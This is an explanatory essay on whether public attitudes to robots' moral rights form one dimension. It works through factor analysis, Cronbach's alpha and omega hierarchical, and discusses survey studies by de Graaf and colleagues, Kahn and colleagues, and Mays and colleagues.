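# Whether attitudes to moral rights for robots form a single dimension

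## What it means for attitudes to robots' rights to have one dimension

Since about 2020, researchers have asked the public whether robots should have rights. Respondents rate short statements, called items, such as "Robots should have the right to own property", often from 1 for strong opposition to 7 for strong support. De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, put twenty such items to 439 people in the United States, Europe and Asia, on rights as different as access to energy and standing for political office. People may have one general willingness to grant robots rights, stronger in some than in others, that affects all their answers. Or they may hold several attitudes, so that knowing a person's view on protecting robots from violence would do little to predict their view on letting robots vote. If there is one attitude, a researcher can add up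 each person's ratings into a single score, but if there are several, that score mixes attitudes that should be measured separately.

For a robot, a right to life might mean that nobody may delete it or shut it down for good, a right to physical integrity that nobody may damage or torment it, and a right to freedom that it may make its own decisions and go where it chooses. Most people would grant all three rights to any adult human and would find it odd to pick among them. For robots, there are arguments both for keeping the three together and for separating them. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that anyone who gives one being less moral weight than another must point to a relevant difference between them, and that some possible artificial intelligences would not differ from humans in any relevant way. A person who reasons this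 way will probably support all three rights more strongly the more humanlike the robot's mind seems.

Yet the same two philosophers discuss an objection that applies to the right to life but not to other rights. If an artificial mind has a backup, destroying one copy might be less serious than killing a human. They reply that engineers could also build minds as fragile and unique as ours, but they concede that copying would probably affect what we owe to minds that have copies. If a being splits into five nearly identical ones and someone kills one of them ten minutes later, that death seems less tragic than the death of a being that never split. Someone who accepts this could care little about a robot's "life" and still object to anyone tormenting it while it runs. Both patterns are therefore philosophically defensible, and only asking people can show which is more common among the public.

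### Moral rights, legal rights and moral patients

A moral right is a claim that others owe it to the holder to respect, whether or not any law recognises it. This sense of "claim" goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A child's claim against abuse, for example, gives everyone else a duty to the child not to commit it, whether or not anyone has agreed to that duty.

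Legal rights have different sources from moral rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* explains, a statute or a court ruling can create them, and so can an act the law recognises for that purpose, such as signing a contract. A legal right can therefore exist without a matching moral right. Companies have a legal right to enter into contracts, and the usual explanation is that treating a company as a person protects human interests. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia in 2017, but this did not settle whether anyone can wrong Sophia. A moral right can also exist where no legislature has ever acted. Survey items rarely distinguish moral from legal rights, and an item on voting more or less forces respondents to consider both at once, since only a law can give anyone a vote.

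A moral patient is a being that can itself be wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the underlying idea as mattering, to some degree, for one's own sake. For example, we have a reason to spare an animal pain for its own sake, whatever the effect on anyone else. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might train them to mistreat humans. That is a reason to protect animals, but it does not make them moral patients. Similarly, a respondent may give the top rating to protecting robots from abuse because of what kicking a robot does to the person who kicks it. That rating does not express a belief that the robot holds a moral right.

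Moral consideration, which means giving weight to a being's interests for its own sake, is broader than granting it rights. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a review of 294 works, Harris and Anthis (2021) note a dispute over whether "rights" is the best word for the subject, partly because moral and legal rights are each only one way of giving a being consideration. A person can think a robot's interests matter and still hesitate to say it has any rights. Evidence about moral concern for robots is therefore relevant to attitudes to their rights, but doesn't measure those attitudes directly.

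### Averages and correlations

Respondents favour some rights far more than others. In de Graaf and colleagues' study, for example, they were more willing to grant robots energy and updates than votes and property. Such a gap alone is not evidence of separate attitudes. Similarly, most pupils in an arithmetic test get the easy sums right and few get the hard ones right, but this does not show that easy and hard sums draw on different abilities.

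Attitudes to two rights form a single dimension when people who support one more strongly also support the other more strongly, even if average support for the two differs. Suppose that four people rate protection from abuse at 7, 6, 5 and 4 on a seven-point scale and, in the same order, rate freedom at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Average support is 5.5 for protection and 2.5 for freedom, but the four people rank in the same order on both, so one attitude accounts for all eight answers. Now suppose that they rate protection at 6, 2, 6 and 2, and freedom at 6, 6, 2 and 2. Both rights average 4, but a person's rating of one doesn't help predict their rating of the other, so two attitudes are needed to account for the answers.

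What differs between the two cases is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how far people who rate one item above its average also rate another item above its average. It is 1 in the first example and 0 in the second. The formula subtracts each item's average before it compares anything, so the general level of support drops out. Whether attitudes to robots' rights form one dimension is a question about correlations across people. (Popularity can still creep back in by a side door, because very popular and very unpopular items tend to correlate weakly even when one attitude governs both.)

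### From ratings to factors

One correlation is enough to show how closely two items are related, but 20 items have 190 pairs, which is too many correlations to take in by eye. Factor analysis reduces them to a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would explain why the items correlate as they do. In an invented survey, 400 respondents answer 20 items, ten on political life and ten on protection and upkeep. Any two items from the same group correlate at 0.6, and any two from different groups at 0.3. Real data are never this tidy, but these values make the arithmetic easy to follow.

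The analyst first arranges the correlations in a table, the correlation matrix, with 20 rows and 20 columns and a 1 for each item's correlation with itself. In the invented survey, 90 pairs of items have a correlation of 0.6 and the other 100 pairs have a correlation of 0.3.

The analyst then looks for the weighted sum of the items that accounts for as much of the variance in the answers as possible, then for a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. These sums are called components, and a component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, measured in units of one item's variance. With 20 items, the eigenvalues always add up to 20. The first component of the invented survey gives every item the same weight, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3 = 9.4. The second gives the political and protective items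 equal weights of opposite sign, so the last term is subtracted and the eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.3 = 3.4. The other eighteen components each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The analyst then has to decide how many factors to keep. An old rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should account for more variance than a single item does. This rule keeps too many components, since even unrelated items correlate a little by chance in any finite sample, which pushes many eigenvalues above 1. Another method is the scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The analyst looks for where a steep fall changes to a gentle slope. In the invented survey, the steep fall ends after the second eigenvalue. On real plots, analysts often disagree about where the bend is.

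Parallel analysis uses a simulation, rather than judgement by eye, to decide how many factors to keep. A computer generates many sets of random data with the same number of respondents and items as the real survey, calculates the eigenvalues of each set, and averages them. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the one in the same position in the random data. Some analysts use a high percentile of the random values instead of the average. With 20 unrelated items and 400 respondents, the largest random eigenvalue is roughly 1.4. The invented survey's eigenvalue of 3.4 is well above that and its 0.4 is far below, so two factors remain. Analysts may still need to use judgement. De Graaf and colleagues' simulation pointed to two factors and possibly a third, so they had to choose how many to keep.

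After choosing the number of factors, the analyst estimates the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is tied to each factor. The loadings have to reproduce the correlations between items. If two items depend only on the same factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If each depends on a different factor, their correlation equals that product multiplied by the correlation between the two factors.

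Many different sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. In the invented survey, the factors as first calculated give every item a loading of 0.67 on one factor, while on the other the political items load at 0.39 and the protective items at −0.39. This looks like a general attitude plus a contrast between the two groups of items. Rotation turns the axes, without changing the fit, until each item is tied as far as possible to one factor. After an oblique rotation, which lets the factors correlate, every item has a loading of 0.77 on its own group's factor and zero on the other's, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. These values reproduce the correlations between items, since 0.77 × 0.77 gives 0.6 within a group and half of that gives 0.3 between groups. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, so the relation between the groups shows up instead as small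 loadings of 0.20 on the other group's factor. The oblique version is more informative for robots' rights because how closely the factors correlate is a large part of what one wants to know.

All of this is exploratory factor analysis, in which the analyst lets every item load on every factor and sees what pattern emerges. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which items belong to which factor, fixes the remaining loadings at zero, and tests how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations. This allows a direct comparison of one-factor and two-factor models fitted to the same answers. An exploratory result from one sample is best treated as a hypothesis to be tested with a confirmatory analysis of new respondents.

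### Three senses of "one dimension"

Researchers who say that attitudes to robots' rights have one dimension can mean three different things.

In terms of factors, the strictest meaning of "one dimension" is that a single attitude produces all the correlations. Once we know how strongly a person holds that attitude, their view on voting doesn't help us predict their view on energy. The invented survey doesn't fit this model. A single factor with equal loadings would make every correlation about 0.44, which is too low for items in the same group and too high for items in different groups.

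A looser reading allows several correlated factors, as long as all the items also load on a general factor. People would then have a broad leaning for or against rights for robots, plus a more specific leaning about politics or about protection. The invented survey fits this reading, because its correlations follow exactly if every item has a loading of 0.55 on a general factor and another of 0.55 on a factor for its own group. In *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, a paper on how to judge whether a test measures one thing, Revelle and Zinbarg (2009) regard a general factor as the realistic ideal for subjects with related but distinguishable parts, for which requiring a single factor would be too strict.

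A model with two attitudes that correlate at 0.5 and a model with one general attitude that has two branches reproduce the same table of correlations, so a researcher who finds two factors in attitudes to robots' rights has not refuted a colleague who believes in a general attitude. With only two groups, the data also cannot determine how strongly each group depends on the general factor, because a single correlation between the groups cannot determine two separate loadings. The figure of 0.55 assumes that both groups depend equally on the general factor. Three or more groups would give the analyst something to test.

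In the remaining sense, attitudes have one dimension if they follow a cumulative order, which psychologists call a Guttman scale. The rights can be ranked from most to least popular, and anyone who grants one right also grants every more popular one. Suppose people answer yes or no to three rights, with protection from abuse the most popular, life second and freedom third. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, a cumulative order permits four: no rights, protection alone, protection and life, or all three. Someone who would grant robots freedom but not protection from abuse breaks the order. With 20 rights, only 21 of over a million possible combinations are permitted, so even a rough fit would be a striking regularity.

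A cumulative order depends on the items' averages, which correlations discard. The invented survey consists only of correlations, so it cannot show whether its respondents follow such an order. The two kinds of evidence can even seem to conflict. Revelle and Zinbarg point out that a scale that measures only one thing can still yield several factors in an ordinary factor analysis if the items differ in how readily people accept them and the link between attitude and answer is not a straight line.

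### Cronbach's alpha and omega hierarchical

Many questionnaire studies skip these distinctions and report one number, Cronbach's alpha, as evidence that the items "hang together". Alpha is an estimate of how consistently a set of items measures whatever it measures. Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues (2005), in *Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH*, give it in a form that shows its weakness:

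α = k² × (average covariance between items) ÷ (variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and for standardised items the covariance is the correlation. The formula includes the average correlation but not how the correlations vary around it. In the invented survey, the average is 0.442 and the variance of the total score is 188 (the sum of all 400 cells of the correlation matrix), so alpha is 400 × 0.442 ÷ 188, or 0.94. Most researchers would call that excellent, even though the survey has two factors.

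A survey of 20 items in which every pair correlates at 0.442 has one factor, yet it has the same alpha (0.94) and first eigenvalue (9.4) as the survey with two groups of items. Only the second eigenvalue differs, at 3.4 for two groups and 0.56 for one. If the political and protective items in the two-group survey were completely uncorrelated, alpha would still be 0.89. Alpha is this high largely because the survey is long, since alpha rises with the number of items. Five items with an average correlation of 0.442 would have an alpha of only 0.80.

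Revelle and Zinbarg make the same case with three artificial data sets from the psychometrician Sijtsma. Each has six items and an alpha of 0.533, although the number of underlying factors ranges from one to three. But another coefficient, omega hierarchical, is 0.53 for the set with one factor and practically zero for the other two.

Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor. It equals the square of the sum of the items' loadings on that factor, divided by the variance of the total score. In the invented survey, twenty loadings of 0.55 (more exactly, 0.548) add up to 10.95, the square is 120, and 120 ÷ 188 is 0.64. So about 64 per cent of the variance in total scores reflects a general attitude to robots' rights, 32 per cent reflects the two narrower attitudes, and 4 per cent comes from single items or chance. Zinbarg and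 colleagues prove that alpha is always higher than omega hierarchical when the items form groups and all have equal loadings on the general factor. If those loadings are unequal, alpha can be higher or lower, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. They also note that people who develop or use scales almost always report only alpha.

The practical risk for a survey on robots is that people with different attitudes can get the same total score. Suppose one respondent rates all 20 items at 4, the neutral midpoint, and another rates the ten protective items at 7 and the ten political items at 1. Both have a total of 80.

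## The view that people separate political rights from protection and upkeep

De Graaf and colleagues argue that the public holds two attitudes to robots' rights. One concerns rights that would make a robot something like a citizen, such as voting, owning property and moving freely between countries. The other concerns protection from abuse and what a robot needs to keep working, such as energy and updates. If they are right, ratings of these two kinds of rights should be scored separately.

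### How the survey worked

De Graaf and colleagues first surveyed 200 people in the United States in April 2020, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They published those results in 2021. In May 2021 they repeated the survey in Europe and Asia, excluding people who did poorly on an English test. They also excluded 39 people from the Asian sample who had grown up in Europe or the United States. This left 97 Europeans, mostly living in Italy, Spain or Germany, and 142 Asians, about half from China. The 2022 paper pools all 439 people.

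Respondents rated the twenty rights, which the researchers had adapted mainly from human-rights treaties. They also judged which capacities robots will eventually have and how convincing they found 21 possible reasons for granting robots rights. The survey did not describe a particular robot. When respondents chose the picture closest to their own idea of one, 61 per cent picked a humanoid. More than half said they knew little or nothing about robots, and 72 per cent rarely or never encountered them, so most had to imagine the robots whose rights they were rating.

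### Two factors in the ratings

De Graaf and colleagues extracted the factors with alpha factoring, which they chose because it works better than other methods on ratings that do not follow a bell curve, and then applied an oblique rotation. Their parallel analysis did not settle whether to keep two factors or three. They kept two because the eigenvalues levelled off after the second, a third factor would have explained less than 4 per cent of the variance, and fewer items loaded on more than one factor in the two-factor solution.

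The first factor has an eigenvalue of 11.08 and explains 55.4 per cent of the variance in the twenty items. The second has an eigenvalue of 1.75 and explains 8.7 per cent. Random ratings would give an eigenvalue of about 1.4, so the second factor is probably not due to chance. But it is much smaller than the first, so other researchers can read the same data as evidence of one general attitude.

Thirteen rights load mainly on the first factor, which the researchers call sociopolitical rights. They include voting, standing for office, property, fair wages, contracts, refusing to provide a service and making copies of oneself. The six functional rights on the second factor are energy, updates, protection from abuse, self-development, a fair trial and processing data. The researchers dropped the pursuit of happiness because it loaded almost equally on both factors, at 0.47 and 0.46. Cronbach's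 alpha is 0.95 for the sociopolitical items and 0.88 for the functional ones. The average respondent leaned against the sociopolitical rights (3.47, where 4 is the midpoint) and in favour of the functional ones (5.02).

Each of the two factors mixes rights from different categories of human-rights law, which gives this view some support. Six of the items come from the United Nations covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. Three of them (energy, updates and self-development) loaded on the functional factor, and the other three (self-decision, refusing services and fair wages) on the sociopolitical one. The covenant on civil and political rights is also split, with a fair trial and protection from abuse on the functional factor, and voting and free expression on the sociopolitical one. If respondents had merely recognised familiar categories of human rights, fair wages should have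 grouped with energy, and protection from abuse with free expression.

### Where life, integrity and freedom fall

Six of the items come closest to rights to life, physical integrity and freedom. The table shows their loadings in the full sample and in the earlier analysis of the Americans alone.

| Right | Item | Sociopolitical (all 439) | Functional (all 439) | Sociopolitical (US 200) | Functional (US 200) |
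|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Shape its own biography | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Life | Not be terminated indefinitely | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Integrity | Not be abused | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Freedom | Make its own decisions | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Freedom | Leave and return to any country | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Freedom | Freedom of expression | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

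The rights to life and freedom group together, while the right to integrity groups with upkeep. This is surprising, because a right against destruction and a right against damage seem closely related. The item on abuse loads almost entirely on the functional factor, as energy (0.77) and updates (0.87) do in the full sample. The five life and freedom items are less clear-cut. They all load noticeably on the functional factor, whereas voting loads on it at −0.23 and property at −0.02. The sharpest contrast in the survey is therefore between votes and updates, with the rights to life and freedom in between but nearer to votes.

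Neither paper reports the correlation between the factors, which determines how distinct they are, but the loadings and the first eigenvalue allow a rough estimate. If the published eigenvalues come from the ordinary correlation matrix, a correlation of about 0.6 between the factors nearly reproduces the first eigenvalue in both samples.

With that value, ratings of protection from abuse would correlate at about 0.58 with ratings of energy, 0.47 with not being terminated and 0.32 with voting. Ratings of not being terminated would correlate at about 0.57 with ratings of voting. These figures are reconstructions, so they show only roughly how separate the attitudes are. People who want to protect robots from abuse are still more likely than others to oppose terminating them, but this link is weaker than the link between protection from abuse and energy.

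### Why protection from abuse goes with upkeep

De Graaf and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of abuse as damage to someone's property. Kicking a delivery robot, for example, damages a company's property. If so, the item measures respect for owners rather than support for a robot's moral right to physical integrity.

The researchers did not test this explanation, and it does not easily account for the item on termination. Permanently terminating a robot destroys the property, yet that item groups with the sociopolitical rights. The explanation could still hold if respondents pictured different people abusing and terminating robots. An abuser may be a vandal acting against the owner's wishes, but the owner is most likely the one who terminates the robot. A right not to be terminated would then stop people from disposing of their own machines.

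This suggests a broader explanation, which de Graaf and colleagues do not discuss: people may distinguish rights that limit an owner's control from rights that do not. An owner loses control over a robot that can refuse services, keep its wages, leave the country or stay switched on. Energy, updates and protection from vandals mostly benefit the owner too. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts what share of citizens will come to support civil rights for digital minds, meaning artificial systems that have experiences, beyond basic protection from harm. The median answer was 30 per cent. One reason participants gave for expecting resistance was that such rights could threaten the existing distribution of power and resources. This fits the explanation, although it is only an expert guess about the public.

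De Graaf and colleagues also raise a more serious doubt about the whole functional factor. Respondents may have granted energy and updates easily because they saw them as operating requirements, much as a car needs fuel. If so, the survey would have found one attitude to rights and another to maintenance, rather than two attitudes to rights. The item on a fair trial counts against this, since no machine needs a trial in order to run, and it loads at 0.55 on the functional factor. But it is only one item, and an ambiguous one, since it also loads at 0.36 on the sociopolitical factor.

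People may also separate protection from upkeep when they assume that the machine has experiences. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 and asked what rights an AI system should have if the respondent were confident that it had subjective experience. More people agreed than disagreed that such a system deserves moral protections, such as respect and protection by the law. Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights, and for "computing rights" to things like energy, maintenance and self-development. Computing rights had the support of 49 per cent of the public and 35 per cent of the researchers.

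Upkeep was about as unpopular as political rights in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, but it was popular in de Graaf and colleagues' survey. The two surveys differ in too many ways to identify the cause, and Dreksler and colleagues compared levels of support, not correlations. Still, their result makes it harder to argue that support for protection and support for upkeep reflect one stable attitude. The separation between protection and political rights seems better supported than the link between protection and upkeep.

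### The US sample on its own

Analysing the 200 Americans alone produced nearly the same two factors, which de Graaf and colleagues called sociopolitical and computing rights in 2021. Each of the twenty items loads more strongly on the same factor in both analyses. Among the Americans, the first factor explained 62.3 per cent of the variance (eigenvalue 12.46) and the second explained 9.2 per cent (eigenvalue 1.84). The sociopolitical items had an alpha of 0.97 and average support of 3.43, compared with 0.88 and 5.11 for the computing items.

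The boundary between the factors is less firm than the lists of items suggest. In 2021 the researchers dropped the right to a fair trial as well as the pursuit of happiness, but in 2022 they kept the fair trial. Its loadings had shifted a little, from 0.52 and 0.43 to 0.55 and 0.36. The researchers had also relaxed their stated limit for an item's loading on the other factor, from 0.3 to 0.4. Under the stricter limit, the 2022 analysis would have lost not only the fair trial but also freedom of expression and the collective pursuit of robots' interests. (The 2021 analysis did not apply its own limit strictly either, since it kept freedom of expression with a loading of 0.40 on the computing factor.)

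The 200 Americans from the earlier study make up 46 per cent of the larger 2022 sample, so the 2022 result is not an independent replication, although De Graaf and colleagues describe it as a replication. The two factors found in the Americans' answers would probably affect the pooled results even if the Europeans and Asians had answered in quite a different pattern.

A better test would analyse the 239 new respondents separately, ideally with a confirmatory model based on the American results. Neither paper does this. The first eigenvalue fell from 12.46 to 11.08 when the new respondents were added, while the second hardly changed. This suggests that the new respondents' ratings correlate less strongly overall, but it does not show whether they divide in the same way as the American ratings.

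### Do different beliefs predict the two attitudes?

If a single attitude produced all the ratings, the beliefs that predict support for sociopolitical rights should also predict support for functional rights. Different predictors would be evidence for two attitudes, and this evidence does not depend on correlations among the rights themselves. De Graaf and colleagues looked for predictors with stepwise regression, which adds one predictor at a time, choosing whichever improves the prediction most, and stops when no remaining predictor improves it significantly.

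The candidate predictors were beliefs about whether robots will have thoughts, feelings and a capacity for interaction (learning, talking, moving and perceiving), beliefs about how humanlike their traits will be, and how persuasive respondents found two kinds of reason for granting rights. Cognitive reasons include language and memory, and compassionate reasons include pain and feelings. The researchers ran the regressions separately in three groups of respondents identified by cluster analysis. The numbers in brackets are standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.4 means that support rises by 0.4 standard deviations when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other selected predictors stay the same.

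| Group | Predictors of support for sociopolitical rights | Predictors of support for functional rights |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to robots' rights (99 people) | Thought (0.42), cognitive reasons (−0.19); 23% of variance | Interaction (0.37); 14% of variance |
| In between (245 people) | Feelings (0.44); 19% of variance | Interaction (0.28), compassionate reasons (0.20), warmth and sociability (0.15); 17% of variance |
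| Least favourable (93 people) | Thought (0.54), cognitive reasons (0.42), uniquely human traits (−0.25); 41% of variance | Thought (0.30), compassionate reasons (0.22), cognitive reasons (0.21); 25% of variance |

In the two more favourable groups, people who expect robots to interact well are more willing to grant them functional rights, but their support for sociopolitical rights depends on whether they expect robots to think or feel. Similarly, in the 2021 analysis, which divided the Americans into four groups, belief in interaction predicted support for computing rights in three groups and support for sociopolitical rights in none. This makes sense if people think that any machine that learns and communicates needs power and updates, but that only a being with a mind should vote or own property.

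However, the method is weak. Beliefs about robots' capacities tend to correlate with one another, so chance differences in the sample can decide which of them a stepwise procedure selects. Belief in feelings could therefore still matter, even though the procedure selected only belief in thought. The researchers also did not test whether any predictor's coefficient differs between the two kinds of rights, which is necessary to support the argument. Two of the four American groups had only 25 and 32 members.

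The way the researchers formed the groups is a bigger problem. They sorted people by their ratings of the rights and the reasons, and then used the reasons and other beliefs to predict ratings of the rights within each group. This sorting removes much of the variation the regression is supposed to explain. The standard deviation of support for sociopolitical rights is 1.46 across the whole sample, but ranges from 0.72 to 0.93 within the three groups. Support for functional rights varies little in the most favourable group, where the average is 6.21 out of 7 and the standard deviation is 0.58.

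Sorting people by the outcome can even reverse its relation to a predictor. If a group includes only people whose combined ratings of reasons and rights are high, someone who finds the reasons only moderately convincing must rate the rights very highly to be included. This creates a negative correlation within the group. It may be why the most favourable respondents seem less willing to grant sociopolitical rights the more convincing they find the cognitive reasons, while the least favourable respondents show the opposite. A regression on all 439 people would avoid the problem. The existing regressions are a reason to look for different predictors in new data, but they add only a little to the case for two attitudes.

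### Children and the robot Robovie

A decade earlier, *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) had found a similar division by a very different method. The study introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to a humanoid robot called Robovie. For 15 minutes the robot chatted with the child, talked about coral in an aquarium and played a guessing game. A hidden operator controlled it, although 81 per cent of the children later rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was doing so. An experimenter then interrupted the game during Robovie's turn and led it into a closet, while the robot objected that this was unfair and said it was scared.

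In interviews straight afterwards, 88 per cent of the children agreed that interrupting Robovie's turn was unfair, and 54 per cent said that it was not all right to put the robot in the closet. Almost all (98 per cent) objected to putting a person in the closet, and none objected to putting a broom there. The children were much less willing to grant Robovie liberty or civil rights. Only 14 per cent denied that a person can own Robovie, and 11 per cent denied that a person can sell it. A third thought it should have a vote in US presidential elections, and 42 per cent thought it should be paid for teaching people about the oceans all day.

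Kahn and colleagues wrote their questions in separate categories, including two questions on ownership and sale and two on voting and pay. Children gave Robovie moral standing more often on the questions about harm and fairness than in either of those categories, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. This supports a separation between protection and political rights in children who had just watched someone mistreat a robot. The interviews did not cover upkeep.

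The finding is also about averages, which cannot show whether the children held one attitude or two. Kahn and colleagues did not factor-analyse the answers, and the alpha of 0.89 for all 14 moral questions together does not settle the question. The wording may also have affected the answers. A child who said yes to "Can a person own Robovie?" may have been stating a fact about robots, whereas the questions about the closet and the game asked whether something was all right.

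The children's answers to four further questions support the idea that control by human owners divides the rights. The interviewer asked them to imagine an Earth with no people left on it, where aliens find Robovie. In this case, 72 per cent said that it would not be all right for the aliens to make the robot their servant, and 63 per cent said that it would not be all right to sell it, up from 11 per cent. Part of that increase may come from the change of wording or from dislike of the aliens, but the children did not think it was all right for just anyone to sell Robovie.

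The last question was whether the aliens may crush Robovie and recycle the material, and 79 per cent said no. This is the study's closest question to a right to life, and it drew about as much support as the questions on unfair treatment and far more than the one on voting. In de Graaf and colleagues' survey, however, support for a robot's right not to be terminated correlates with support for its right to vote. Both results can be true, since the first is about average support and the second is about correlations. But crushing a robot is violent as well as final, while "terminated indefinitely" could just mean switched off for good. If a survey of adults included an item on violent destruction, it might load on the same factor as protection from abuse.

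## The view that one general attitude lies behind all the rights

De Graaf and colleagues found two factors that correlate with each other, so people who are more willing than most to let robots vote also tend to be more willing to protect them from abuse. Someone who believes in a general attitude would treat this correlation as the main result and expect a single score per person to lose little information.

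### A questionnaire with one factor for rights

The clearest evidence for this view comes from a different questionnaire. In *The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale*, Mays, Cummings and Katz (2024) set out to build a general measure of public attitudes to robots' rights. Their exploratory factor analysis produced three factors, which they call rights, responsibilities and capabilities. Respondents rate the 30 items in the final version on a seven-point scale. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires on human–robot interaction, lists all 30 under *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale*.

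Five of the items concern responsibilities, such as respecting human life, and six ask whether it is acceptable to build robots with certain abilities, such as jumping higher than any person. The other 19 cover a wide range of rights, including the rights to vote, serve on juries, become citizens, form trade unions, receive pay, hold copyrights, take time off, believe what they like, and marry or adopt other robots. The items on pay and marriage belong to the same factor, even though it is easy to imagine someone who would pay robots for their work but finds robot marriage absurd.

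One item, that robots should be able to decide for themselves when they get turned off, is close to a right to life. It groups with the items on voting and pay, just as the right not to be terminated did in De Graaf and colleagues' survey. Items close to a right to freedom also group with political rights in both questionnaires. Two research teams using different items therefore agree that people who are more willing to give robots political rights are also more willing to give them more control over their own existence.

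But the 19 items include no right to energy, maintenance or protection from abuse. The nearest are a robot's right to sue anyone who commits crimes against it and its right to a say in software updates. Suing requires legal standing, and a say in updates gives the robot control over its maintenance, whereas De Graaf and colleagues asked only whether robots should receive maintenance. Almost all 19 items would probably count as sociopolitical rights in De Graaf and colleagues' scheme, so their two-factor view also predicts a single factor here. The scale shows that the sociopolitical attitude is broad, but not that it extends to physical integrity.

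Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database rated the scale 85 per cent because it met 11 of the 13 points on their checklist. Among other things, they credited the developers with explaining how they chose the number of factors, testing the factor structure, and reporting reliability and validity. The scale failed the other two points because the reviewers judged that the final items do not capture the construct as the developers defined it, and because the developers had fewer than ten respondents per item in the initial set.

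The reviewers do not explain their first criticism. A likely reason for it is that the developers define the construct as attitudes to robots' entitlement to rights, while 11 of the 30 items concern duties or physical and mental abilities. This matters little here, because the 19 rights items can be analysed separately. The small number of respondents per item matters more, because loadings vary more between small samples, and a weak second factor among the rights would be harder to distinguish from chance.

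Shortening a questionnaire can also make attitudes look more uniform. Developers commonly drop items that load weakly or on more than one factor. This makes the scale easier to score, but it may remove the rights that depend on a separate attitude. A single factor among the remaining items is therefore weaker evidence of one general attitude than a single factor among all the rights the developers first considered.

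### A second look at De Graaf and colleagues' eigenvalues

De Graaf and colleagues' list does include protection and upkeep, so their data are a harder test of the idea that there is one general attitude. The first eigenvalue is 11.08 and the second 1.75, a ratio of more than six to one. In the invented survey with ten political and ten protective items, the ratio was less than three to one.

A simplified model can estimate from these two eigenvalues how strong a general attitude would be. This estimate is illustrative, and De Graaf and colleagues did not publish it. The model puts 14 items in a sociopolitical group (the 13 that the researchers kept, plus the pursuit of happiness, which loaded very slightly more on that factor) and six in a functional group. It assumes that any two items from the same group have correlation *w* and any two from different groups have correlation *b*.

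In this model only two eigenvalues can be large, and they satisfy two equations:

first + second = 2 + 18*w*

first × second = (1 + 13*w*)(1 + 5*w*) − 84*b*²

The published eigenvalues add up to 12.83, so *w* is about 0.60. Their product is 19.39, which makes *b* about 0.44. (The 84 is the number of pairs with one item from each group.)

The published alphas provide a rough check on the model. If the items correlated at 0.60, alpha would be 0.95 for the 13 sociopolitical items and 0.90 for the six functional items. The published values are 0.95 and 0.88, so the model is close, although the functional items probably correlate slightly below 0.60.

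The correlation between the two factors is *b* divided by *w*, or about 0.72. This is higher than the 0.6 estimated above from the published loadings, because the simplified model ties each item to only one factor. In the published analysis, many items also load slightly on the other factor, and these loadings account for some of the correlation between the groups. In the simplified model, the correlation between the factors has to account for all of it.

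As in the invented survey, the second eigenvalue shows that one attitude doesn't explain everything. If every pair of rights had the model's average correlation of 0.53, the first eigenvalue would be about the same, at 11.04, but the second would fall from 1.75 to 0.47.

### How much of the total score is general

Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the general factor. If both groups of rights depend equally on a general attitude, each item has a loading of 0.66 on the general factor and 0.41 on the factor for its own group. The 20 general loadings add up to 13.2, and the square of that is 174. Dividing 174 by the variance of the total score, 221, gives an omega hierarchical of 0.79. The two narrower attitudes account for another 17 per cent of the variance, and single items and chance account for the remaining 4 per cent.

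This is well above the 0.64 of the invented survey, so a person's total score would correlate at about 0.89 with their general attitude. That is close enough for many practical purposes, such as comparing large groups of people.

Convention partly determines whether 0.79 is high enough to treat the rights as one dimension. Psychologists who develop questionnaires on anxiety or distress face the same problem, since almost none of their scales measure exactly one thing. *Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)* explains that a scale is called "essentially unidimensional" if one large general factor mainly drives the answers and any smaller factors have little effect on the scores.

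To judge this, they combine omega hierarchical with two other numbers. The first, explained common variance, is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain. It is 0.72 in the model. The second, the proportion of uncontaminated correlations, is the share of item pairs whose correlation reflects only the general factor. Here those are the pairs with one item from each group, which make up 84 of the 190 pairs, or 0.44. A low proportion is a warning, because many of the correlations then also reflect the narrower attitudes.

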